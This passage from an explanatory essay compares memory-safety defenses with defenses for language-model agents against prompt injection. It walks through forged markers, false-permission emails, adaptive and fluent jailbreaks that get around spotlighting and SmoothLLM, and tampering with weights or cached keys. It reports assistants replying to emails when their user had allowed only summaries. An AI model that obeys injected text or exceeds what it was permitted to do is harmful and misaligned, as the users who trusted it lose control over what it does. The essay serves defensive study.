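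That exception seems too generous. Pant and colleagues argue that knowing where a token came from isn't enough, since untrusted text still feeds into the computation that chooses the model's actions. The same is true of ASIDE. In their proof, Pant and colleagues also infer that the model must fail on some input because finite training can't guarantee correct behavior on every input, which doesn't follow. The argument is a reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't prove that every trained model can be broken.

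A gate fixed at zero would enforce the separation of instructions from data rather than only signal it to the model, but if every attention head had such a gate, the model couldn't read the document.

Some tasks also require a model to follow instructions it finds in outside text, such as the steps for installing a program. Non-executable memory has a similar exception for web browsers, which turn a page's JavaScript into machine code and need permission to run it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nobody has defined a boundary between instructions and data for skills, the files of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task. It cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

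### When a document gives no orders

Even if a model never obeyed instructions in documents, an attacker could still put false information in them. If a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices, and one of them lists the attacker's bank account, the agent can send the attacker money while obeying only the user.

This resembles code reuse in that the attacker brings no instructions, so a rule about where instructions may come from never applies. The attacker uses the payment tool and the user's request, much as the older attack uses libc. But return-oriented programming makes the processor run code in an order the programmer never intended, whereas the agent here performs the task it was given, with a wrong value. That is closer to the attack on the login program's name field. Shacham showed that fragments of code can be combined to do anything an attacker likes, but researchers haven't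 shown that false statements alone can give an attacker the same control over an agent. The attacker is largely limited to actions that the user's task already involves.

Current defenses for AI agents separate instructions from data, but they don't separate trustworthy data from the rest. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied untrusted text that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. Against agents with these defenses, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time.

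False claims of permission are harder to classify. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant whose user had allowed it only to summarize messages. Some emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while otherwise identical ones said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly replied to 54.0 percent of the first kind and 49.8 percent of the second. With SecAlign training, the rates were 88.2 and 85.1 percent.

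The false claim made little difference in this test. The larger problem was that both models exceeded what the user had allowed, and SecAlign's training, which is meant to defend against injected commands, made this worse. Claims tailored to the target worked much better in a further test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the attacker and the email assistant. The attacker rewrote the emails over several rounds and got the assistant to send a reply in 96.7 percent of scenarios. It usually invented an earlier message from the user, which combines false content with a forged source.

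Refusing to act on any such claim would also block the true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email requesting a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. Suppose the agent can't check this, and true and false emails look identical. If it pays with probability p, it wrongly pays a fraudulent request with probability p and wrongly refuses an honest one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to one for any p, and better separation of instructions from data doesn't change the sum. Only outside evidence can reduce it, such as a record of approvals that the sender can't edit.

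## Address randomization and randomized prompts

Code reuse works only if the attacker knows where the useful code is. A return-into-libc attack, for example, needs the exact address of a libc function. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) hides that address by loading a program's parts at different places each time the program starts. The overflow still happens, but a wrong address usually just crashes the program. The defense therefore depends on keeping the address secret, and an attacker can try to guess or steal it.

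### Guessing one layout in 65,536

Entropy measures how hard the secret is to guess. If all layouts are equally likely,

entropy in bits = log₂(number of possible layouts)

so each extra bit doubles the number of layouts. The Linux patch PaX also randomized addresses. On 32-bit Intel processors it could vary only 16 of the 32 bits in a library's address. Twelve of the others give a byte's position within its page, and PaX left the top four alone to avoid breaking memory into small pieces. Sixteen bits allow 2^16, or 65,536, layouts.

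If the layout stays the same while the attacker guesses, the attacker can try each of the 65,536 possible layouts once. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point, so the search takes (65,536 + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 32,768. If the layout changes at random after every attempt, a failed guess rules nothing out, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/65,536 and the average rises to 65,536. Changing the layout after every attempt therefore only doubles the expected number of guesses, which is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness to a fixed layout.

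In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues tried this on an Apache web server to which they had added an overflow. A wrong guess crashed only one of the server's child processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds and averaged 216. Brad, a contributor to the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that the speed depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs wouldn't do. Shacham and colleagues had used Apache's default setting. A server that accepted fewer connections would have slowed the attack, but 32,768 guesses aren't many for a computer.

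A monitoring program could detect all those crashes and respond to them. But if it shuts the server down, anyone who can cause a crash can take the site offline. If it alerts an administrator instead, the attack will probably be over before the administrator has worked out what is happening.

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to solve the guessing problem because at least 40 bits would be available for randomization. At the speed of the Apache test, searching 40 bits would take about 115 years on average. But operating systems don't always use that many. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 bits for libraries on 64-bit Linux and 19 on Windows 10. At the same speed, a search would take about ten days on Linux and half an hour on Windows. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has at most nine bits for its virtual offset, or 512 positions, according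 to *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020).

### How one leaked address reveals the rest

High entropy doesn't help if the program reveals an address. PaX moved each large area of memory as a block, so the distances within a block stayed the same. Suppose an attacker learns from any copy of libc that one function starts 1,000 bytes in and another starts 5,000 bytes in. If the program then reveals that the first function is at address 701,000, the attacker knows that libc begins at 700,000 and that the second function is at 705,000.

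Defenders can shuffle smaller pieces, such as pages or functions, so that one leaked address reveals less. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) treats this finer randomization as a fix for such leaks. But Monrose and Yao (2020) point to attacks that get past most fine-grained schemes by finding pages of code and assembling the code-reuse attack while the program runs.

Some leaks don't require a flaw in the program. Processors take slightly different amounts of time to handle different addresses, and an attacker can measure the difference. *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023) reports finding the region that holds the Windows 10 kernel, among 262,144 possible positions, in 60 milliseconds on average.

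Reshuffling helps more against leaks than against guessing. A leaked address is useless once the layout has changed, so frequent reshuffling limits the damage.

### Prompt markers that change with every request

Some defenses for language models use a similar secret. The software puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. If the markers are always the same, an attacker can write the closing marker into a document and put instructions after it, so that they appear to be outside the untrusted text. Pant and colleagues point out that these forged markers produce the same vectors as real ones. Randomizing the markers prevents the forgery as long as the attacker can't predict them.

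*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark untrusted text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text, datamarking puts a symbol between all its words, and encoding converts it into a format such as base64, which capable models can read. In the paper's tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, attacks succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time without marking, and delimiting cut that rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 percent on a summarization task, and encoding reduced it to zero but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The 1,000 attacks were all variations on a simple order to reply with a single keyword.

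The Microsoft team advised developers to assume that attackers have read the system prompt and to choose a new random marker for each call. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/N^k. Five characters from a set of 30 give 24.3 million possible markers, far more than the 65,536 layouts of 32-bit PaX.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a defense called polymorphic prompt assembling, which picks a pair of markers at random from a list for each request. Across 1,200 known attacks, the attack success rate was 1.83 percent on GPT-3.5, 1.92 percent on GPT-4, 4.28 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers left adaptive attacks to future work.

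Their formula for the remaining risk also shows the limits of the method. Suppose the list has n markers, a correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with probability b. Then

risk = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × b

If an attack has a 5 percent chance of working without knowledge of the marker (b = 5 percent), the total risk is 5.95 percent with 100 markers and 5.0001 percent with a million. Adding markers makes the marker harder to guess but doesn't reduce b.

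*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaced the list with a new marker computed for each request. This limits the damage from leaks, as reshuffling does in ASLR. Models still repeated the marker in all attacks that tried to extract it, but the leaked marker was useless for later requests. The success rate of one disguised, urgently worded attack fell from 88 to 38 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash it fell from 45 to 38 percent, which could be due to chance.

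### Whether the model relies on the marker

The drop on Llama may have occurred because the new markers made the boundary clearer to the model. Unlike the old ones, they had a long string of characters and explicit labels for the beginning and end. Making the markers harder to learn probably doesn't explain the drop, because the attack was a fixed text that apparently made no use of them, and no marker leaked in any of those runs with either method.

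Wang and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. Long markers with explicit labels worked better than short ones, and emoji worked poorly, although an emoji can be just as hard to predict. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with a fixed list of markers, changing only the wording of the system prompt that explained them moved attack success between 21 and 95 percent across five wordings. A secret marker therefore gives little protection unless the model also treats the marked text as data, and the role probes showed that the style of a text can outweigh its tag.

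A marker can even work for a reason unrelated to marking. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. Further experiments indicated that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to respond to the trigger phrases. An attacker who knew this could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

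*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting against attackers who adapt to it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without such prompt-based defenses. This suggests that the markers were not the main obstacle, because if they had been, the successful attacks should have included ways around them.

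The version of spotlighting they describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against, so the result doesn't show how well encoding or random datamarking would resist attack. But one successful attack on a related defense presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task. Such an attack doesn't depend on where the untrusted text begins or ends.

Markers also can't separate useful instructions from harmful ones in the same document. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which one file contained both a hint they needed and an unrelated instruction they should ignore. Spotlighting and another prompt-only defense reduced obedience to the unrelated instruction less than most defenses that used a second model to check or clean the text, but they left agents better able to finish the task. One cleaning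 method cut GPT-5.4 mini's obedience from 65 to 3 percent, but it also removed the hint, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36 to 1 percent.

Training can make a model rely more on a marker. *LTBD* (2026) proposes four delimiters whose embeddings are learned while the rest of the model stays fixed. If no ordinary text produces those embeddings, an attacker can't type the delimiters even after learning what they are. Such a defense is closer to ASIDE's rotation than to ASLR because it needs no secret, though the model still has to act on the delimiters.

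### A vote among altered copies

A defense can also consist entirely of breaking up an attack's text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that changing a few characters usually disables an optimized jailbreak suffix. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A classifier labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns an answer from the majority.

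The secret here is which characters the defense will change. In the researchers' example, a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10 percent of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes to the suffix are enough to disable the attack, it will fail in nearly every copy.

The vote then amplifies whatever happens in the individual copies. With ten copies, an attack needs at least six harmful answers to win. If it survives in each copy independently with probability p,

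chance of winning = sum over t from 6 to 10 of C(10, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(10 − t)

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten.

| Share of copies in which the attack survives | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 30 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 37.7 percent |
| 70 percent | 85.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.8 percent |

Voting across altered copies of a prompt protects the model against an attack that usually fails after small changes, but it makes an attack that usually survives them even more reliable. Both effects grow with the number of copies.

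With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of optimized suffixes to below 1 percent, from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2. An attack adapted to the defense did no better, although it was still a suffix attack. Ten copies require about ten times as much computation, and altering the text makes ordinary answers worse. With 5 percent of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

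The mathematical guarantee holds only if an attack fails once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic version. But neither guarantee is much use against an attack written in fluent prose, which has no fragile suffix. A model can usually still understand a story about a chemist with no rules when a tenth of its letters are wrong. Robey and colleagues found the defense weaker against fluent attacks, whose success rate it only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4.

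Later attacks exploited this difference. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an attack that targets meaning instead of exact wording. The attack succeeded 92 percent of the time without a defense and 96 to 100 percent against three versions of SmoothLLM. The success rates of two older attacks fell by 12 to 34 percentage points against the same versions.

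In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM on six newer open-weight models with 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language. The average success rate was 13.3 percent without the defense and 15.2 percent with it. Four of the models refused every prompt even without the defense. On Phi-4, the rate rose from 24 to 38 percent with the defense. A single comparison would show a difference that large by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the study made 30 comparisons between models with and without a defense, so the increase may not be real. But the defense didn't help on average, even though nobody had designed these prompts to defeat it.

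### What an attacker has to know

A return-into-libc attack needs the exact address of a library function. If the address is wrong by a single byte, the attack normally fails, so randomizing addresses stops an attacker who can't guess or steal the right one. An injected instruction doesn't need this precision, because it can work at many positions in a document and in many wordings. The attacker doesn't have to know which marker the software has chosen or which letters it will change. Randomizing prompts stops attacks that depend on the randomized detail, such as a forged closing marker or a suffix that stops working when a few characters change, but attackers can switch to attacks that don't.

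A failed injection also sets the attacker back less than a wrong address does. A wrong address crashes the process, but an agent that ignores an injection usually carries on with its task. An attacker with access to the same model can make all the failed attempts in private and send the victim only the version that worked.

Address randomization can give two computers running the same program different memory layouts, so an address learned from one is useless on the other. Companies using the same language model can choose different markers, or even randomly mask different parts of the key-value cache, but they still share the weights that make the model respond to a persuasive sentence. An attack that relies on those weights can therefore work against more than one company. Training separate weights for each customer would be expensive and might not be enough, since attackers have already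 transferred suffixes from open models to closed ones.

Knowledge gained from one attack can also help with the next. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes attacking agents that keep and update a database of strategies, which helps them on later targets. Unlike a leaked address, a successful strategy doesn't expire when the program restarts. In one test, the researchers ran an adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its standard external defenses switched on. The test did not specifically study randomized markers. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios using at most 25 queries to the model, compared with 2 for an existing attack. Current models are clearly not easy targets, but resistance fell as the attacking models got stronger.

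## Integrity checks on control flow, cached state and weights

Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks each jump against a list of destinations that the program's design allows, so it still works against an attacker who knows every address, whereas address randomization fails once the attacker learns the right one. Later defenses extended such checks to stored pointers and then to ordinary data. A language model's weights and cached keys are also stored bytes, so operators can check them in much the same way.

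### The allowed jumps of a small program

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues published the first practical version of control-flow integrity (CFI) in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). Their *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (2005) defines CFI to mean that a running program follows only paths that a fixed policy sets in advance.

In an example program, the function runMenu first calls showAccount to display an account. If the user wants to delete the account, runMenu asks for a password, calls showAccount again so the user can confirm, and then calls eraseAccount. Both calls to showAccount go through a pointer in memory, which lets the programmer switch to a different display function later.

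| Jump | Allowed destinations |
|---|---|
| First and second calls in runMenu, through the pointer | The start of showAccount |
| Third call in runMenu | The start of eraseAccount |
| Return from showAccount | Just after the first call, or just after the second |
| Return from eraseAccount | Just after the third call |

The third call needs no check, because its destination is part of the program's read-only code. But the pointer and the return addresses are in writable memory. If an overflow overwrites the pointer with the address of eraseAccount and there is no CFI, the first call deletes the account before anyone has typed a password.

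Control-flow integrity (CFI) adds a label to the code at each allowed destination. Before a call through a pointer, the program checks that the destination has the label for that call. If an attacker has redirected the pointer to a function with the wrong label, such as eraseAccount, the program halts. The attacker may know all the labels but can't change them, and non-executable memory prevents the attacker from running new code with a copied label.

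### Coarse labels and ambiguous returns

Working out every destination that a pointer may legitimately hold is hard in a large program, so many early versions of CFI used only a few labels, such as one shared by all function starts and another shared by all points just after a call. With such coarse labels, eraseAccount has the same label as showAccount, so the attack on the pointer succeeds. In 2014 several research teams built complete code-reuse attacks using only jumps that coarse versions of CFI allow.

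Windows had a coarse check called Control Flow Guard by 2015. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Microsoft removed Control Flow Guard from its bug bounty program in 2018, and a finer version called XFG appeared in 2019. XFG also compares function types, meaning the kinds of values functions take and return. But a type check can't distinguish showAccount from eraseAccount if both take an account number and return nothing.

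Even the finest possible labels leave returns vulnerable. The table allows showAccount to return to either of two places. During the first call, an attacker can overwrite the return address with the address just after the second call. The program then continues straight to eraseAccount and skips the password, although the table allows every jump it made.

A shadow stack prevents this by recording where each call came from. At every call, the processor saves the return address twice, once on the ordinary stack and once on a second stack that ordinary instructions can't write to. When the function ends, the processor compares the two copies and halts the program if they differ. Unlike a canary, a shadow stack also catches a stray pointer that changes only the return address. Recent Intel and AMD processors have shadow stacks built in.

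### Attacks that make only allowed jumps

Suppose runMenu stores the result of the password check in the variable passwordOK. An overflow sets this variable to 1 after the user types a wrong password. The program then displays the account, returns to the right place and deletes the account. It makes the same jumps as it would for a user who typed the right password, so checking only the jumps cannot detect the attack.

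This is a data-only attack, like the one on the login program's name field. Hamlen's lecture slides, *Control-Flow Integrity (CFI)*, describe two separate policies that a secure program needs: CFI, which constrains jumps, and memory safety, which constrains writes. A data-only attack violates only memory safety.

### Signed pointers and tagged memory

Two newer defenses check pointers and writes in hardware. The first, pointer authentication, protects a pointer with a short code:

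code = function of (secret key, address, context)

The context can be, for example, the pointer's position on the stack. The processor stores the code in the pointer's unused bits and recomputes it before the program uses the pointer. An attacker who overwrites the address also needs the matching code. If the code has 16 bits, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. But an attacker can sometimes copy a pointer that the program has already signed for the same context. Pointer authentication also doesn't protect variables such as passwordOK.

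The second defense, memory tagging, does cover ordinary data. The program's memory allocator gives each piece of memory a small secret number, its tag, and puts the same tag in the pointer to that memory. On every read or write, the processor compares the two tags and blocks the access if they differ. Neighboring pieces get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next always fails. The allocator also changes a piece's tag when the program reuses the memory, so the processor blocks any access through a leftover pointer to the old data.

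Arm, which designs the processor technology in most phones, published its tagging extension in 2019. Its tags have four bits and therefore 16 possible values. If an attacker's write lands on memory with a random tag, it passes with a probability of 1/16, or 6.25 percent. An attack that needs n independent matches succeeds with probability

(1/16)^n

which is one in 256 for two matches and one in 4,096 for three.

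Four bits is far fewer than the 16 that failed to protect the Apache server. If a program restarts after each crash and the attacker can keep trying, one match takes 16 attempts on average. Tags work better when attackers need to avoid detection. A spyware operator who needs one match and tries once on each of 100 phones would succeed on about six and cause crashes on the other 94, any of which could expose the attack.

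Tags protect whole pieces of memory but not the fields inside them. If the login program stores the name and the isAdmin flag in one record, both have the same tag, so the ninth byte still makes the user an administrator.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement in its first year

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes the most ambitious use of memory tagging in consumer devices so far. The feature, abbreviated MIE, came with the iPhone 17 and protects the kernel and more than 70 other programs. It also works on Macs with an M5 processor or later, according to Apple's security guide.

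Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) combines tagging with allocators that place data of different types on different memory pages. Pages are too large to separate small pieces of the same type, so MIE uses tags for those. Using tags only for these pieces limits the number of tag checks, which take time. Apple rejected a mode of Arm's design that reports a bad access only after a delay, because an attacker could exploit the delay.

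The tags have to stay secret. Timing differences in Apple's first version of pointer authentication, introduced in 2018, would have let an attacker identify a valid code. Researchers found similar leaks of memory tags on Google's Pixel phones. Apple designed its new processors so that tag values can't affect this kind of timing, and it often changes the source of its random tags.

Apple's own attack team tested MIE against exploits from real spyware campaigns and against newer flaws that seemed most likely to get past it. The team couldn't rebuild any of the old exploits, even by substituting new flaws. Apple acknowledged that MIE doesn't stop some flaws, including overflows within a single piece of memory, but called them extremely rare.

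In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of a Mac's kernel with MIE, which is meant to stop improper writes, switched on. The exploit let an ordinary user take full control of the Mac. It was data-only, so even a perfect check on jumps would not have caught it. One of Calif's researchers found the flaws on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, helped find the flaws and build the exploit, but getting past MIE also took human expertise.

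In October, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone Duo running iOS 27.1, removing Apple's restrictions on the phone. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* says the jailbreak bypasses MIE. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reports that Calif won't release a tool and that iOS 27.2 fixes the flaws. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported a jailbreak that persists after an update to iOS 27.2, even with Apple's strictest security setting on.

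A small team working quickly can therefore beat MIE. But Apple had promised to make spyware more expensive, not impossible, and these demonstrations don't measure that cost well. The Mac exploit started from an account on the machine, whereas spyware usually has to infect a phone remotely. Failed attempts to get past MIE also rarely become public. The security blog ironPeak, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), still called MIE "a real improvement" after the May exploit.

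### Flipped bits in a model's weights

A model's weights are easier to check than a running program's data because the weights shouldn't change while the model is in use, so any difference from the original is a fault or an attack.

Lin and colleagues ruined an image-recognition model with a single bit flip, but the damage was easy to notice because nearly every answer was wrong. More recent research has produced subtler changes. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported in October on work by the security company Eclypsium. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second demonstration, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

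Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice it. The company used Nvidia hardware but said other hardware is also exposed. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. The two chosen examples show that altered weights can produce plausible wrong answers instead of nonsense, but they don't show how reliable the attack is or how much else it changes in the model.

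The first protection against flipped bits is error-correcting memory. It stores extra bits with each group of data bits, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. After one flip, the original is still the nearest valid pattern, so the memory restores it. After two flips, the memory can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can leave the stored bits one flip away from a different valid pattern. The memory then changes them to that wrong pattern and reports no serious error.

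Nvidia had told owners of its cards to turn on error correction to protect against Rowhammer, but in 2026 the GPUThor attack bypassed it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that on four models of workstation card with error correction on, the attack let a program without special privileges take full control of the computer. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the cards, all from Nvidia's older Ampere generation. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* calls the attack partially effective and this kind of server attack largely theoretical.

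A checksum can catch changes that error correction misses. The operator computes a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short number that almost any change would alter, then later recomputes it and compares the two. With a 256-bit hash, a random change goes undetected about once in 2^256 cases, regardless of how many bits flipped.

A checksum detects a change only when someone computes it. If an operator checks the weights once an hour and an attack comes at a random moment, the altered model answers questions for half an hour on average before the next check. Checking more often takes more work because each check has to read all the weights, which take up 140 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each.

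The reference hash also has to be stored where the attacker can't reach it, like the second copy on a shadow stack. An attacker with full control of the computer, as in the GPUThor demonstration, could replace the reference or switch off the check. A match proves only that the weights are the ones the operator approved, so the check won't detect tampering with the training data if its effects were already in the approved copy.

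### Altered keys in the cache

The key-value cache grows as the model processes and generates text, so there is no single approved copy to check it against. Hossain and colleagues' attack on cached keys cut the F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, from 77.4 to 7.2. F1 measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one. Accuracy fell less, from 91.0 to 69.5 percent, on a test of whether a film review is positive.

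The size of the change matters for interpreting these figures. If an attacker adds a vector δ to a cached key, the token's attention score changes by

change in score = (q · δ) / √d

Hossain and colleagues added random noise to the keys. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, a token's attention score typically shifts by σ times the query's length, divided by √d. For a query of length √d, the typical shift is σ. After softmax, a shift of σ multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by e^σ.

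The paper's description of its set-up lists noise levels up to 0.2, which for such a query would change a weight by a factor of about 1.2. But the fall to 7.2 came from a noise level of 5, a factor of about 148, which makes attention close to random. The result confirms that answers depend on the cache, but such heavy damage would be hard to miss, and the result gives little evidence about an attacker who wants to change one answer quietly.

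The same study tested three defenses. One periodically clears cached entries, one ignores a random part of the cache, and one averages attention over time to soften sudden changes. The task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Defense | Attack | Accuracy | Running time compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some keys set to zero | 60.0 percent | 1.00 |
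| Periodic clearing | Some keys set to zero | 60.0 percent | 0.69 |
| Random masking | Random noise | 60.0 percent | 0.70 |
| Smoothed attention | Rotated keys | 60.0 percent | 0.75 |

GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, also scored 60.0 percent in every case. A third model, Gemma-7B, scored zero even without an attack, because its output didn't match the labels in the test.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the defenses offer limited but meaningful protection against mild corruption. The experiment can't support this. The attack did no measurable harm without a defense, so a defense had no loss to prevent. Random masking and smoothed attention also faced attacks that the researchers didn't run on undefended models in this test, so their scores have no baseline. And 60 percent is a poor score on this task, because about two-thirds of the sentence pairs in the full dataset mean the same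 thing and a program that always answered yes would do better. Finding out whether the defenses work would require testing them against the noise that cut the SQuAD score to 7.2.

None of the three defenses checks whether a key has changed. A checksum could detect this, but Hossain and colleagues leave such integrity mechanisms to future work. The serving program vLLM, which never rewrites a full block of its cache, could compute a checksum when a block fills and verify it before each use. A block that is still filling would need a new checksum with every token.

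Checksums on the cached keys would catch a Rowhammer flip or a stray write by another program. They would do less against the attacker Hossain and colleagues describe, who may have compromised the serving program itself. That program would have to compute the checksums, so an attacker who controlled it could compute a valid one for the altered keys.

### When the model computes the corrupted state itself

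Checksums don't help against an attacker who uses only text, because the model computes the corrupted state correctly from the text it was given, so every checksum matches. Using a longer hash or checking more often wouldn't help.

CFI can do more than a checksum because its list of allowed jumps comes from the program's source code and not from whatever the program happens to compute. A similar check for a language model would need a set V of valid states and would accept a state s only if

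s is in V

Someone would have to define V without relying on the untrusted text. If V is too broad, it will admit attacks, as coarse versions of CFI did, and if it is too narrow, the check will reject ordinary documents. A compiler can derive much of CFI's list from the source code, but a model's designers never specify what each number in its internal state should mean, because training determines that.

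No published work seems to supply such a specification for a model's whole internal state. Ye and colleagues' work on roles comes closest, for the single property of where each token came from, because the true source is known. But reading the role from the state takes a learned probe, which only estimates the boundary of V. Known-answer detection sets an exact requirement, that the model output a secret key, but this checks only the output on one task, and an attack can succeed while the model still outputs the key. Other defenses check an agent's planned actions, which are easier to list than valid internal states.

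A narrower specification might be practical for some rules. For example, an operator could require that after reading any document, the model still correctly answers "May this file leave the company?" The software could run this test on a copy of the internal state so that the question wouldn't affect the conversation. The test would catch the kind of forgetting Le Mercier and colleagues measured, but only for rules that someone had thought to list. A correct answer wouldn't guarantee safe behavior, since a model can identify a risk in its reasoning without guarding against it.

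## Memory-safe languages and limits on what a corrupted model can do

Canaries, non-executable memory, address randomization and control-flow integrity all leave a program's flaws in place. Defenders can instead remove a whole class of flaw, so that no input can trigger it, or assume that some attacks will succeed and contain the damage. Removal has worked well in software, but the best examples for language models so far are of containment.

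### Programs that the compiler rejects

Rust, a memory-safe language that Google uses in Android, prevents the stray write itself. Part of this protection is a bounds check. If a Rust program keeps a name in an array of eight bytes, every access to position i requires that

0 ≤ i < 8

Positions are numbered from zero, so the ninth byte of "abcdefgh!" would go to position 8. The test fails, and the program stops before it writes the byte, so the isAdmin flag keeps its value. Each check adds one comparison, which the compiler can leave out when it can prove that i is always in range.

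A bounds check doesn't catch a stale pointer, which points to memory that the program has already given up. Rust deals with these through ownership. Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when its owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference can't outlast the value, and no other code may change the value while a reference for reading it is still in use. The compiler enforces these rules before the program ever runs. For example, it rejects this fragment:

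```
let mut names = vec!["Ann", "Bo"];
let first = &names[0];
names.push("Cy");
println!("{}", first);
```

The fragment makes a list of two names, borrows the first entry, adds a third name and prints the borrowed entry. The third line is the problem because, if the list has no room for another name, the program moves it to a larger stretch of memory and frees the old stretch, leaving "first" pointing at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent code, which may work for years until an attacker gets the program to put something else in the freed memory. In Rust, swapping the last two lines fixes the error because the program then finishes using the reference before the list changes.

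Some necessary code, such as code that controls hardware, can't follow these rules. Rust lets programmers put it in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows certain operations that it can't check. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

### Fewer flaws in Android without a rewrite

Google used Rust mainly for new parts of Android and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2022) reported that about 21 percent of the new native code in Android 13 was Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety flaw in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

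Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News' *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years. The share dropped below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than three-quarters between 2019 and 2024, so their share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

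It may seem odd that safe new code could have this effect while the old code remained. But programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, and the total stays high only if new code keeps adding more. Let F be the number of flaws, r the share that programmers fix each year and n the number that new code adds:

flaws next year = (1 − r) × F + n

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each year programmers fix a fifth of the flaws while new code adds 200. The total stays at 1,000. If the new code adds none, the total falls to 800 after one year, 640 after two and about 330 after five, without anyone rewriting an old file.

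Android's count fell by at least 26 percent a year on average, which is close to this example. But the count includes only flaws that people discovered, and Google was still adding some C++ and improving other defenses during those years. Without a version of Android that didn't adopt Rust to compare with, it is hard to tell how much of the decline Rust caused.

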